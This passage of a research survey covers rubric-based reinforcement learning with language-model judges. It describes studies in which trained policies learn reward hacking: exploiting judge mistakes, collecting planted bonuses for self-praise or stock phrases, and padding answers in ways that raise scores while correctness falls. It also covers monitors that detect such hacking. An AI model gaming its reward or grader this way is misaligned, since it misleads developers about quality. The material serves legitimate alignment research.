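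But a judge can match the experts' level of agreement just because vague criteria lead the experts to disagree. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting to write criteria for 80 tasks, and reviewers asked for improvements to 41.4% of the criteria. When two more experts marked a sample of the responses, agreement reached a kappa of 0.912. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The PRBench experts' kappa was 0.589. If met and unmet criteria were equally common, 0.912 would correspond to a macro-F1 of about 96.

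The best judge on ProfBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 78.2, which is its macro-F1 minus a penalty for favouring particular models' responses. The penalty would have to be very large to explain the gap, so judges still make many mistakes on criteria that experts apply consistently. These mistakes can also matter more in training than disagreements between experts, because a single judge can repeat the same mistake and a policy can learn to exploit it, whereas the physicians' disagreements depended mostly on the case.

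### Long reports and coding sessions

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues tested 18 judges on research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and records of coding sessions averaging 49,400. Human annotators supplied the correct verdicts for 2,458 criterion-output pairs. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones, so random guessing scores 50.

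| Judge | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The best models did about as well as the annotators, even though the test favoured the annotators. Two groups of people labelled everything, and the researchers rechecked only the cases where the groups disagreed, so any mistake that both groups made was counted as correct. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers had removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify.

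GPT-OSS-120B matched the frontier models on short medical and science answers but was 12 points behind the best judge on coding sessions. A judge that is accurate on short answers may therefore be less accurate on long records.

The judges' two main mistakes were accepting partial evidence and adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In one example, an assistant rightly refuses to reveal a secret key but discloses the hidden instruction behind the refusal. The criterion forbids quoting or paraphrasing that instruction, but the judge marks the criterion as met because the assistant kept the key secret.

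Strong judges with similar scores made mostly different mistakes. The errors of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview overlapped by an average of 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding, so a vote among different models might correct many of these errors. Polling the same model repeatedly helped up to about three to five votes, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

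Changing the judge's instructions had unpredictable effects. Telling judges to require explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's coding score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, even though Kimi K2.6 is the stronger judge.

### How much a rubric helps the judge

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a rubric helps a judge recognise the better of two medical answers. Each of the 3,027 pairs contained an answer vetted by clinicians and a worse version that the model o3 made by editing it, for instance by removing a safety warning or replacing specific advice with generalities. Judges of several sizes rated each answer from 1 to 10, with and without a rubric. The rubric made every judge more accurate, and the smaller judges improved the most. Rubrics written without a reference answer helped less.

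The deliberate edits probably exaggerate the benefit. A rubric drawn from a good answer lists what that answer contains, and the edits remove some of that content. Two responses from the same policy rarely differ in this way, since each may include points the other lacks.

Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies with judges of different sizes. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the rubric raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. It made almost no difference with a 14-billion-parameter judge (24.9% and 25.0%), but raised the score from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini. The rubric again helped most with the smallest judge, but the benefit didn't shrink steadily as judges improved.

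Judges can be tested against human ratings of writing, without deliberate edits. In *RAVEL* (2026), experts scored texts written by language models, and a judge then scored the same texts in pairs. Across four writing tasks, the judge's preferences matched the experts' 88% to 92% of the time with a rubric and 72% to 78% without one.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small judges with a rubric gave exam answers the same scores as the most expensive judges. Without the rubric, the judges gave higher scores and agreed less with each other. Nearly all of the rubric's effect came from the official answer it contained, which let the judges compare answers instead of solving the problem. Rubrics therefore help judges less on training prompts that have no official answer.

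A specific question doesn't help if the judge is too weak to answer it. Mu and colleagues tested four sizes of grader on yes-or-no propositions about responses. The smallest was right 43.8% of the time, worse than guessing, and the others were right 68.1%, 74.8% and 93.6% of the time. The researchers had refined the grader's instructions on the same responses, so accuracy on new ones could be lower.

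Among newer models, the benefit of size levels off. On ProfBench, GPT-4.1 mini scored 20.8 points higher than GPT-4.1 nano, but GPT-4.1 scored only 0.5 points higher than mini. Letting a judge reason first raised the score by 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. More reasoning often increased the judge's bias towards particular models' responses, but this matters less with GRPO because every response in a group comes from the same policy.

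### One criterion at a time

In *RubricEval*, judging each criterion in a separate call raised GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy from 70.4% to 82.2% and that of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 69.9% to 77.4%. However, the way the researchers built the test favours separate calls. They kept only criteria on which four models had disagreed when judging whole checklists at once. For the easier part of the test, they took the correct verdicts from the same models' judgements of individual criteria.

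Peng and colleagues' test avoids this problem because it has human labels. For coding sessions, every judge they tested lost accuracy when a single call covered four or five criteria, often by more than 10 points. For research reports, the changes were small and went in both directions. Mahmoud and colleagues likewise found little difference on medical answers. Separate calls therefore seem most worthwhile when the judge has to search a long record for evidence.

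Asking for an explanation before the verdict also improved accuracy in *RubricEval*, by 6.7 points for GPT-4.1 and 8.4 for the Qwen model with separate calls. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on criteria where the four models eventually agreed, but only 56.0% on the difficult ones, where they still disagreed. Two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, supplied the reference verdicts for the difficult criteria, and some of these may be wrong. In a sample from the whole test, human annotators agreed with 85% of the reference verdicts.

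### Leaving the comparison to code

For criteria that have exact targets, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses a language model to extract the value from each response and code to check it against the target. The model isn't shown the target or the image that the question is about, because it might copy the right value from the target or work out the answer from the image, and then credit the response with it.

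To test this design, the researchers created 1,000 responses with deliberate failures, 250 of each kind. The table shows how often each method gave false credit.

| Kind of response | Code compares the values | Model judges everything |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to deceive the judge | 18.0% | 21.2% |

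On ordinary responses, accuracy was 95.0% with code and 95.3% without it, so testing only on those responses would not have shown the code's benefit. Hiding the target and the image from the model helped about as much as the code did. When the model could see both, false credit on deceptive responses rose to 22.4%.

Code can't correct a value that the model extracts wrongly. Deceptive responses received false credit 21.4% of the time on criteria checked by code and 13.7% of the time on criteria the model judged directly. This shows that a deceptive response can still cause the model to extract a wrong value, but not that using code increased false credit, because the two groups contain different criteria.

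The researchers also trained the model that extracts values and judges criteria, using verdicts from several frontier models as the correct answers. Its accuracy on individual criteria rose from 71.7% to 95.0%, and the share of responses for which it got every criterion right rose from 51.9% to 87.3%. Part of the gain came from following the required procedure, since the untrained model had often chosen the wrong kind of check. Accuracy on the criteria it judged directly also rose, from 77.0% to 93.1%. No human experts checked the frontier models' verdicts, so the trained judge may have learned those models' mistakes.

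## Experiments in which the model learns to exploit the judge

Researchers test whether a policy learns to exploit its judge's mistakes by grading its responses at regular intervals with both the training judge and stronger judges. All the judges apply the same rubric, so a growing gap between their scores is caused by the training judge, not by something the rubric omits.

### One policy, two judges

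Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, twice on medical prompts and twice on science prompts. In each field, GPT-4o-mini judged one run and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B judged the other, with all other settings the same. Every 25 steps, the reference panel of three frontier models graded the policy's answers to 300 held-out prompts.

The researchers wanted to know how much of what the policy had just learned was real. They defined the exploitation rate at checkpoint $t$ as

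$$E_t=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}\,J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\,N_{ik}},$$

where $w_{ik}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for prompt $i$. $N_{ik}$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and $J_{ik}$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%. The measure is conservative, because a single panel member who accepts the criterion is enough to keep it from counting as exploitation.

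Under GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

A rising rate alone doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting the judge more. Once real improvement slows, the judge gives fewer correct new credits, so the rate rises even if it gives false ones at the same pace. Better evidence is that GPT-4o-mini's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250, then slipped to 36.0% by step 450.

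HealthBench gave similar results with different rubrics and another grader, GPT-4.1.

| Training step | Judge: GPT-4o-mini | Judge: GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The policy trained under GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200. The paper reports that it then lost 25% of its gain, although the listed scores work out to 19%. Either way, the policy kept most of its improvement, so the main harm from the weak judge was that the second half of training was wasted.

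The researchers repeated the medical run with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the larger policies earned higher scores from the panel. Each configuration had only one training run.

### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four main runs. GPT-5.4 described the judge's error in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. One criterion in their data requires a response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (a thinning of the blood). The table uses invented responses to show how each type of error could occur with that criterion.

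| Error | Share of false credits | Response that a judge might wrongly credit |
|---|---|---|
| The response meets only part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass." |
| The judge assumes something the response doesn't state | 34.6% | "Pregnancy thins the blood, so mild anaemia is common." |
| The judge accepts related content instead of the required content | 29.4% | "The body makes much more blood during pregnancy." |

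The judge's instructions already said that a response must satisfy every part of a compound criterion, so stating the rule was not enough. Splitting such criteria into separate ones might prevent many errors of the first type, but would do little about vague wording.

The mix of errors hardly changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B. On the untrained policy's responses, it had given false credit only two to four times as often. Training therefore seems to have widened the difference, although the two counts use slightly different definitions. The policy could exploit GPT-4o-mini without an unusual trick, because language models often write partial and vague answers anyway and this judge rewarded them.

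### How good the judge has to be

A judge's agreement with frontier models does not reliably predict whether it will train the best policy, which complicates the obvious remedy of using a more accurate judge. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 models with a range of judges on HealthBench and on PRBench's legal and financial tasks. Three frontier models then graded the trained policies.

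On HealthBench's hard conversations, the judges Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B each agreed with the frontier models with an F1 of about 0.76. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained under Gemma did about as well as it did under any other judge tested. The same policy trained under Qwen3-8B, the model it had started from, ended up worse than before training. A judge that shares the policy's weaknesses may miss the mistakes the policy makes, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. Self-judging doesn't always fail. Goel and colleagues trained a policy to write research plans with a frozen copy of itself as the judge, and the plans improved.

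Very inaccurate judges did harm training. LFM2 24B had an F1 of 0.54, and a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained with it as the judge fell well below its starting score. But the best judges were not the most expensive. Grading 1,000 HealthBench responses cost about $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers used only for evaluation.

These results don't show that cheap judges are safe in long training runs. Plesner and colleagues trained for about 100 steps. At that point, Mahmoud and colleagues' policy was still improving on HealthBench, and it didn't start to decline until after step 200. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run a dedicated test for reward hacking.

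Another option is to use several judges. *Judging the Judges* trains on the scores of an ensemble and makes the disagreement among its members part of the reward. But an ensemble can only correct mistakes that its members don't share. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examines judges that wrongly doubt the same kind of correct answer. The trained model learned to refuse to give those answers even when it knew them, and using a jury of judges didn't prevent this. These judges withheld deserved credit, but a vote also wouldn't correct undeserved credit that every judge gives.

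### Finding the stopping point without outside judges

If a policy peaks partway through training, a developer can keep the best checkpoint. That checkpoint is hard to identify, because the training judge's scores keep rising and grading every checkpoint with frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure called the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubrics.

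A model writes much better answers when it can see the rubric. Before training, the panel gave the medical policy 75% of the available points when the policy's prompt included the criteria and 25% when it didn't. Rubric training should teach the policy to write the better answers without seeing the criteria, so the gap between the two scores measures how much it still has to learn.

At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample 10 responses to each of 300 questions. They then compute each response's probability under the same policy with and without the rubric in the prompt:

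$$\Delta_t=\text{average of }\big[\ell_t(y\mid x)-\ell_t(y\mid x,\mathcal{R})\big].$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the average log-probability per token, $x$ is the question, $\mathcal{R}$ is the rubric, and $y$ is a response written with access to the rubric. The value is normally negative. At $-0.1$, removing the rubric makes a typical token about 10% less probable. At zero, removing it makes no difference, so the policy already writes as if it could see the criteria.

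This calculation doesn't use the training judge, so the judge's mistakes can't raise the result directly. Under GPT-4o-mini, the gap narrowed until the middle of training and then levelled off or widened again. Under GPT-OSS-120B, it kept narrowing until the end. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

The benefit of stopping at that point was small, though. In the medical runs under GPT-4o-mini, across the three policy sizes, the panel scored the checkpoint chosen by the gap at most 0.13 points below the best checkpoint. It scored the checkpoint chosen by the training judge between 0.45 and 1.81 points below the best. The measure also assumes that the rubric describes a good answer, so it can't detect a fault in the rubric itself.

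### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows beforehand which of the judge's errors a policy will exploit, and it's hard to say afterwards when the exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by planting a known bias. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the response against the rubric, and the other checks only whether the response has a particular feature, such as praise for itself. The policy trains on

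$$r=r_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b,$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the rubric score, from 0 to 1, and $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see when the policy starts to collect the bonus instead of improving its answers.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, HealthBench and an instruction-following dataset called VerInstruct. On each task, they tried four biases, one per run. The biases favoured particular words or phrases, a fixed format, a warm tone, and self-praise.

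Wang and colleagues date the onset of hacking to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses that contain the feature have each passed a threshold. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common result. The table also gives an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the feature was less common in good responses than in poor ones.

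| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular phrases | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Fixed format | None | – |
| VerInstruct | Warm tone | None | – |

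Hacking began sooner when the feature was already about as common in good responses as in poor ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the task reinforces such a feature along with the good answers, but does little to reinforce a feature that appears mostly in poor answers. Two of the eight settings showed no hacking, which they think is because the features were too rare for the policy to come across them in time. Each setting had only one main run, so the evidence for this pattern is only suggestive.

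Once hacking began, it spread faster when the policy could produce the feature more easily. When the researchers directly asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for words, tone and self-praise, but only 66% of the time for the format. The format bias also spread the most slowly.

The next table shows how the trained policies did on tests of the skills they had trained on. IFBench tests precise instructions.

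| Training | HealthBench | IFBench, after training on VerInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| No planted bias | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Bonus for words or phrases | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Bonus for warm tone | 43.2 | – |
| Bonus for fixed format | – | 27.3 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

On HealthBench, the model scored 47.4 when trained without a planted bias. With the self-praise bonus, it scored 36.1, well below the untrained model. The other two biases eliminated some or nearly all of the gain from training. On IFBench, every policy trained with a bias scored below the untrained model.

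A general test can miss this damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers, the policy that had learned on VerInstruct to praise itself scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without the bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model comparing the answers favored some of the same habits.

### From planted biases to natural ones

Planting a bias lets researchers study how exploitation develops once a judge has a strong, consistent preference, and test detection methods against a known answer. It doesn't show how often real judges have preferences this strong. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics have about 26 criteria per prompt, so wrongly crediting one criterion adds about 0.04 to the score if all are weighted equally. CHERRL's bonus of 0.5 is equivalent to about 13 such errors. Hacking began earlier with a larger bonus. With the HealthBench phrases,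 it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0.

Natural biases are also less consistent. A real judge may favour confident wording on some criteria and length on others, and a feature that earns undeserved credit in one response may be useful in another. The clean judge in CHERRL has natural biases of its own, which the experiment can't separate from quality. When two of the researchers graded a sample of responses by hand, their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

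*Which Loopholes Get Found?* studied flaws that judges already had, though it used mathematics answers and no rubrics. For each type of bad answer, it multiplied how often the starting policy wrote it by how often the judge accepted it, and predicted that the policy would exploit the type with the highest product first. This prediction was correct in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred. The type that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of them. This may help explain why the false credits in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs were so ordinary, since a policy writes incomplete answers far more often than bizarre ones.

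Even this experiment was partly artificial, because the bad answers were so rare that the researchers had to add examples to the policy's fine-tuning data. Without them, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. Fixing one flaw also may not help for long. In two runs, the researchers repeated the training with a rule that rejected the type of answer the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited another type instead, only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

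### Reading the training log

A friendly closing line, like the stock words that Dynalize penalised, looks harmless in a single response but suspicious if it spreads during training. Wang and colleagues built an agent, a language model with tools for reading files and running code, to look for such changes. It can see the prompts, rubrics, responses and total rewards, but not the split between the clean score and the bonus. It compares early responses with late ones and guesses which feature the policy has learned to exploit. It then counts how often that feature appears at different training steps and narrows down when it began to spread.

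The agent, running on Qwen3.5-plus, reported hacking in all six runs where it had occurred. Its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of an 82-step error on the gradual format bias. The same model in Claude Code, a general coding tool, was off by 33 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which judged three responses at each of 16 steps without comparing steps, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The agent cost about five cents per run.

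The agent was better at identifying when the hacking happened than at explaining it. For the run that rewarded phrases such as "feel free", it cited the phrase as evidence but diagnosed the problem as inflated length. A developer who acted on that diagnosis might penalise length and leave the bias towards those phrases in place. The researchers didn't report results for the two runs without hacking, so the agent's rate of false alarms is unknown. The agent read each log after training had finished, when it could compare the beginning with the end, so catching the problem during training would be harder.

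### Hiding some of the criteria

*Rubric Dropout* tries to prevent exploitation by omitting a random share of each rubric's criteria at every step, so a trick that earns false credit on one criterion isn't rewarded every time. At least three criteria always remain. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds no judge calls.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on prompts outside the training data. The medical policy answered HealthBench's hard conversations, and the science policy answered questions from ResearchQA, a test built from survey articles. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies.

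| Criteria omitted | Medicine: best score | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Without dropout, the medical policy peaked around step 240. By step 600, its score from GPT-4o-mini had reached 72%, and the gap between the two judges had widened from 29 to 44 points. The science policy declined much further. Its late responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all ran to the length limit.

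Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With half the criteria omitted, the science policy still lost 16.4 points between its peak and step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The best scores were similar with and without it, so dropout offers little to a developer who can identify the best checkpoint and is more useful to one who can't. In science, stopping a run without dropout at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, about 10 points more than dropout's later average.

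Omitting too many criteria removes the guidance the rubric is supposed to give. In medicine, omitting about 60% of them lowered the later average to 27.7, slightly below the result without dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses produced an even lower average, 27.0. The researchers suggest that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria the policy is already learning to exploit.

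If two criteria require nearly the same thing, the model can still be rewarded for the same trick when only one is omitted. A variant called Block Dropout therefore groups criteria with similar wording and omits whole groups. In the paper's comparison, it scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in both fields and at all three model sizes.

Some of these differences may be chance. The medical 4-billion-parameter policy is the only one the researchers trained twice with each kind of dropout. With ordinary dropout, it averaged 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The researchers use the higher result to show that dropout helps and the lower one to show that Block Dropout helps more. If the runs were swapped, both gains would disappear. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the larger science policy are bigger than this variation, so they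 are the best evidence for the method.

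## Experiments in which the model exploits what the rubric leaves out

A policy can raise its reward by exploiting what the rubric omits, even when the judge makes no mistakes. For example, if a rubric for a medical question lists ten facts but has no criterion about false statements, an answer with all ten facts and three dangerous errors earns full marks.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

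Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in their medical run judged by GPT-OSS-120B, the more accurate of their two training judges. The reference panel of three frontier models compared the trained and untrained policies' answers to 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it did not.

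On the 432 prompts where both comparisons had a clear winner, the panel's preferences with the rubric were almost unrelated to its preferences without it. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 18.5% of the prompts where it preferred that policy with the rubric, and on 13.6% of the prompts where it preferred the untrained policy with the rubric.

In the comparison without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7. The table gives average ratings on held-out prompts from the training collection and on HealthBench.

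| Quality | Held-out prompts: before training | Held-out prompts: after | HealthBench: before training | HealthBench: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

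On the held-out prompts, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. On HealthBench, answers grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and the overall rating fell only slightly.

A developer who relied on HealthBench's own scoring would have missed even that slight decline, because the policy's score on it rose by about 10 points during training.

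A more accurate training judge reduced the drop in overall rating but didn't prevent it. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by about 1 point with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B.

### Why contents are easier to list than faults

A presence criterion is met when an answer includes something it should, and an absence criterion when it avoids a fault. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts into these types.

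| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence criteria** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
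| No breach of a specific constraint | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence criteria** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

With these weights, avoiding faults adds little to a policy's reward. On a scale from 0 to 100, the improvement on presence criteria added about 13.4 points to the average reward, and the decline on absence criteria subtracted about 0.2. Even if the trained policy had failed every absence criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points on them compared with the untrained policy. The biggest improvement was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which a policy can often satisfy by adding a stock sentence about seeing a doctor. But the panel's safety rating without the rubric fell slightly.

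This imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list the contents of a good answer by consulting a reference answer or an expert, but the possible faults are much more numerous, and many appear only once the policy starts generating answers. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. Under a rubric that checks only the capital, this answer gets full marks. Adding a criterion about the continent would catch the error, but the next answer might give the wrong river or population.

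One general criterion, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", covers all these errors but is much harder to apply, because the judge must check every claim in the answer, usually without a reference for most of them. Confirming that an answer includes a particular fact only requires finding one passage.

Longer answers also contain more claims that could be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues followed 200 prompts through eight checkpoints and compared each prompt's results with its own average to control for differences in difficulty. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of incorrect claims was not correlated with the number of criteria met (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come from answers making more claims.

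HealthBench has a similar but smaller imbalance, with 76.1% of its weight on presence criteria and 22.5% on absence criteria. Its score can therefore rise for the same reason as the training reward, so it is a poor test of whether training has added faults.

### Can judges without a rubric be trusted?

Judges without a rubric have biases too. Researchers at Meta removed sections from published computer-science papers, had a language model write replacements, and asked judge models to choose between each replacement and the original. The judges preferred the AI-written section 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). But a bias towards polished, wide-ranging text would have helped the trained medical policy, so it doesn't explain why Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the shorter answers.

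The panel's instructions are a more likely source of bias. Judges had to rate an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. The correctness scale also counted errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more, so an answer three times as long with the same error rate would get a lower rating. These instructions were in effect a second rubric, applied to every prompt, that put more emphasis on faults. The experiment shows that the two standards disagree strongly, but physicians or patients would have to determine which one better describes a useful answer.

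Judges given a rubric may not apply it faithfully. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the text of the rubrics, without the responses, and could partly predict the judges' verdicts. When the researchers reversed the meaning of a response or a criterion, the judges often failed to change their verdicts.

Even if the medical answers did get worse, nobody has shown that the shortage of absence criteria caused it. The weighted sum may also have contributed, because it lets an answer make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out.

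Researchers could test how much absence criteria matter by training policies on the same prompts while varying the weight on those criteria. In the earlier experiments, removing pitfalls did not lower HealthBench scores, but HealthBench is made up mostly of presence criteria, so its scores could easily fail to reflect the benefit of penalising faults.

In the closest thing to a controlled test, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained creative-writing policies on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence, for 200 steps. Performance on the chosen criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined, so the decline most likely came from qualities the criterion left out.

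### Looking for omissions before training

The simplest remedy is to add one general criterion to every rubric. Viswanathan and colleagues, for example, use a universal criterion that requires a direct response without unnecessary material.

This criterion covers off-topic content without anyone having to predict its form, but the judge must decide what counts as unnecessary, which brings back some of the broad judgement that a rubric is supposed to replace. A policy can also make up the lost points on other criteria. On a list of five equally weighted criteria, a policy that fails the universal one loses only a fifth of the reward.

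Yang and colleagues look for specific omissions instead. Their method, RubricArmor, has one language model try to exploit the rubric before any policy trains on it:

1. An attacker writes a response that is meant to satisfy every criterion while containing a serious fault.
2. A judge checks whether the response earns full marks.
3. A second judge, which assesses quality separately, checks that the fault is real and serious.
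4. Another model revises the rubric to catch the fault, using a record of earlier attacks so as not to undo previous repairs.
5. The method keeps the revision only if the response now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria.

The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision. The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs. They counted how often the better response scored higher, with half credit for ties.

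| How the rubric was written | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 70.1% |
| By describing possible faults, without writing responses | 71.7% |
| By writing responses that pass, without deliberate faults | 72.8% |
| By comparing strong responses (Zhang and colleagues' method) | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Describing faults without testing them in a response helped little overall, and it reduced accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat questions from 74.7% to 69.1%. The researchers suggest that repairs based on unconfirmed faults can penalise good responses. This may also help explain why some pitfalls written in advance bring no benefit. RubricArmor's improvement didn't come from much longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria on JudgeBench rose only from 4.4 to 4.7.

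Yang and colleagues then trained three policies on 2,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure, though often by a small margin. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, Zhang and colleagues' method scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval (40.0 against 39.6), but RubricArmor scored higher when the results were adjusted for length (33.6 against 31.9). The researchers describe this as indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the gains didn't depend on longer answers. They didn't report whether the policies found faults that the attacker had missed. This could happen because training reinforces anything that raises the reward, including behavior the attacker didn't try.

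### Adding criteria as the policy changes

Some methods revise the rubric during training to fix faults as they appear. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) compare responses from the current policy with responses from a reference policy and turn the differences into new criteria, many of which concern transparency, practicality, organisation and reasoning. Their method, OnlineRubrics, improved results by up to 8% over training on fixed rubrics, on tests that included AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and GPQA. None of these three tests is graded with a rubric, so the gains don't come only from satisfying rubrics better.

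DR Tulu, a research agent from 2025, was also trained with rubrics that change. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes DR Tulu's method as choosing the criteria that best separate the responses in the current batch. This gives GRPO differences to learn from, but it could overlook a fault that every response shares, such as bloat, because a criterion against that fault wouldn't separate them.

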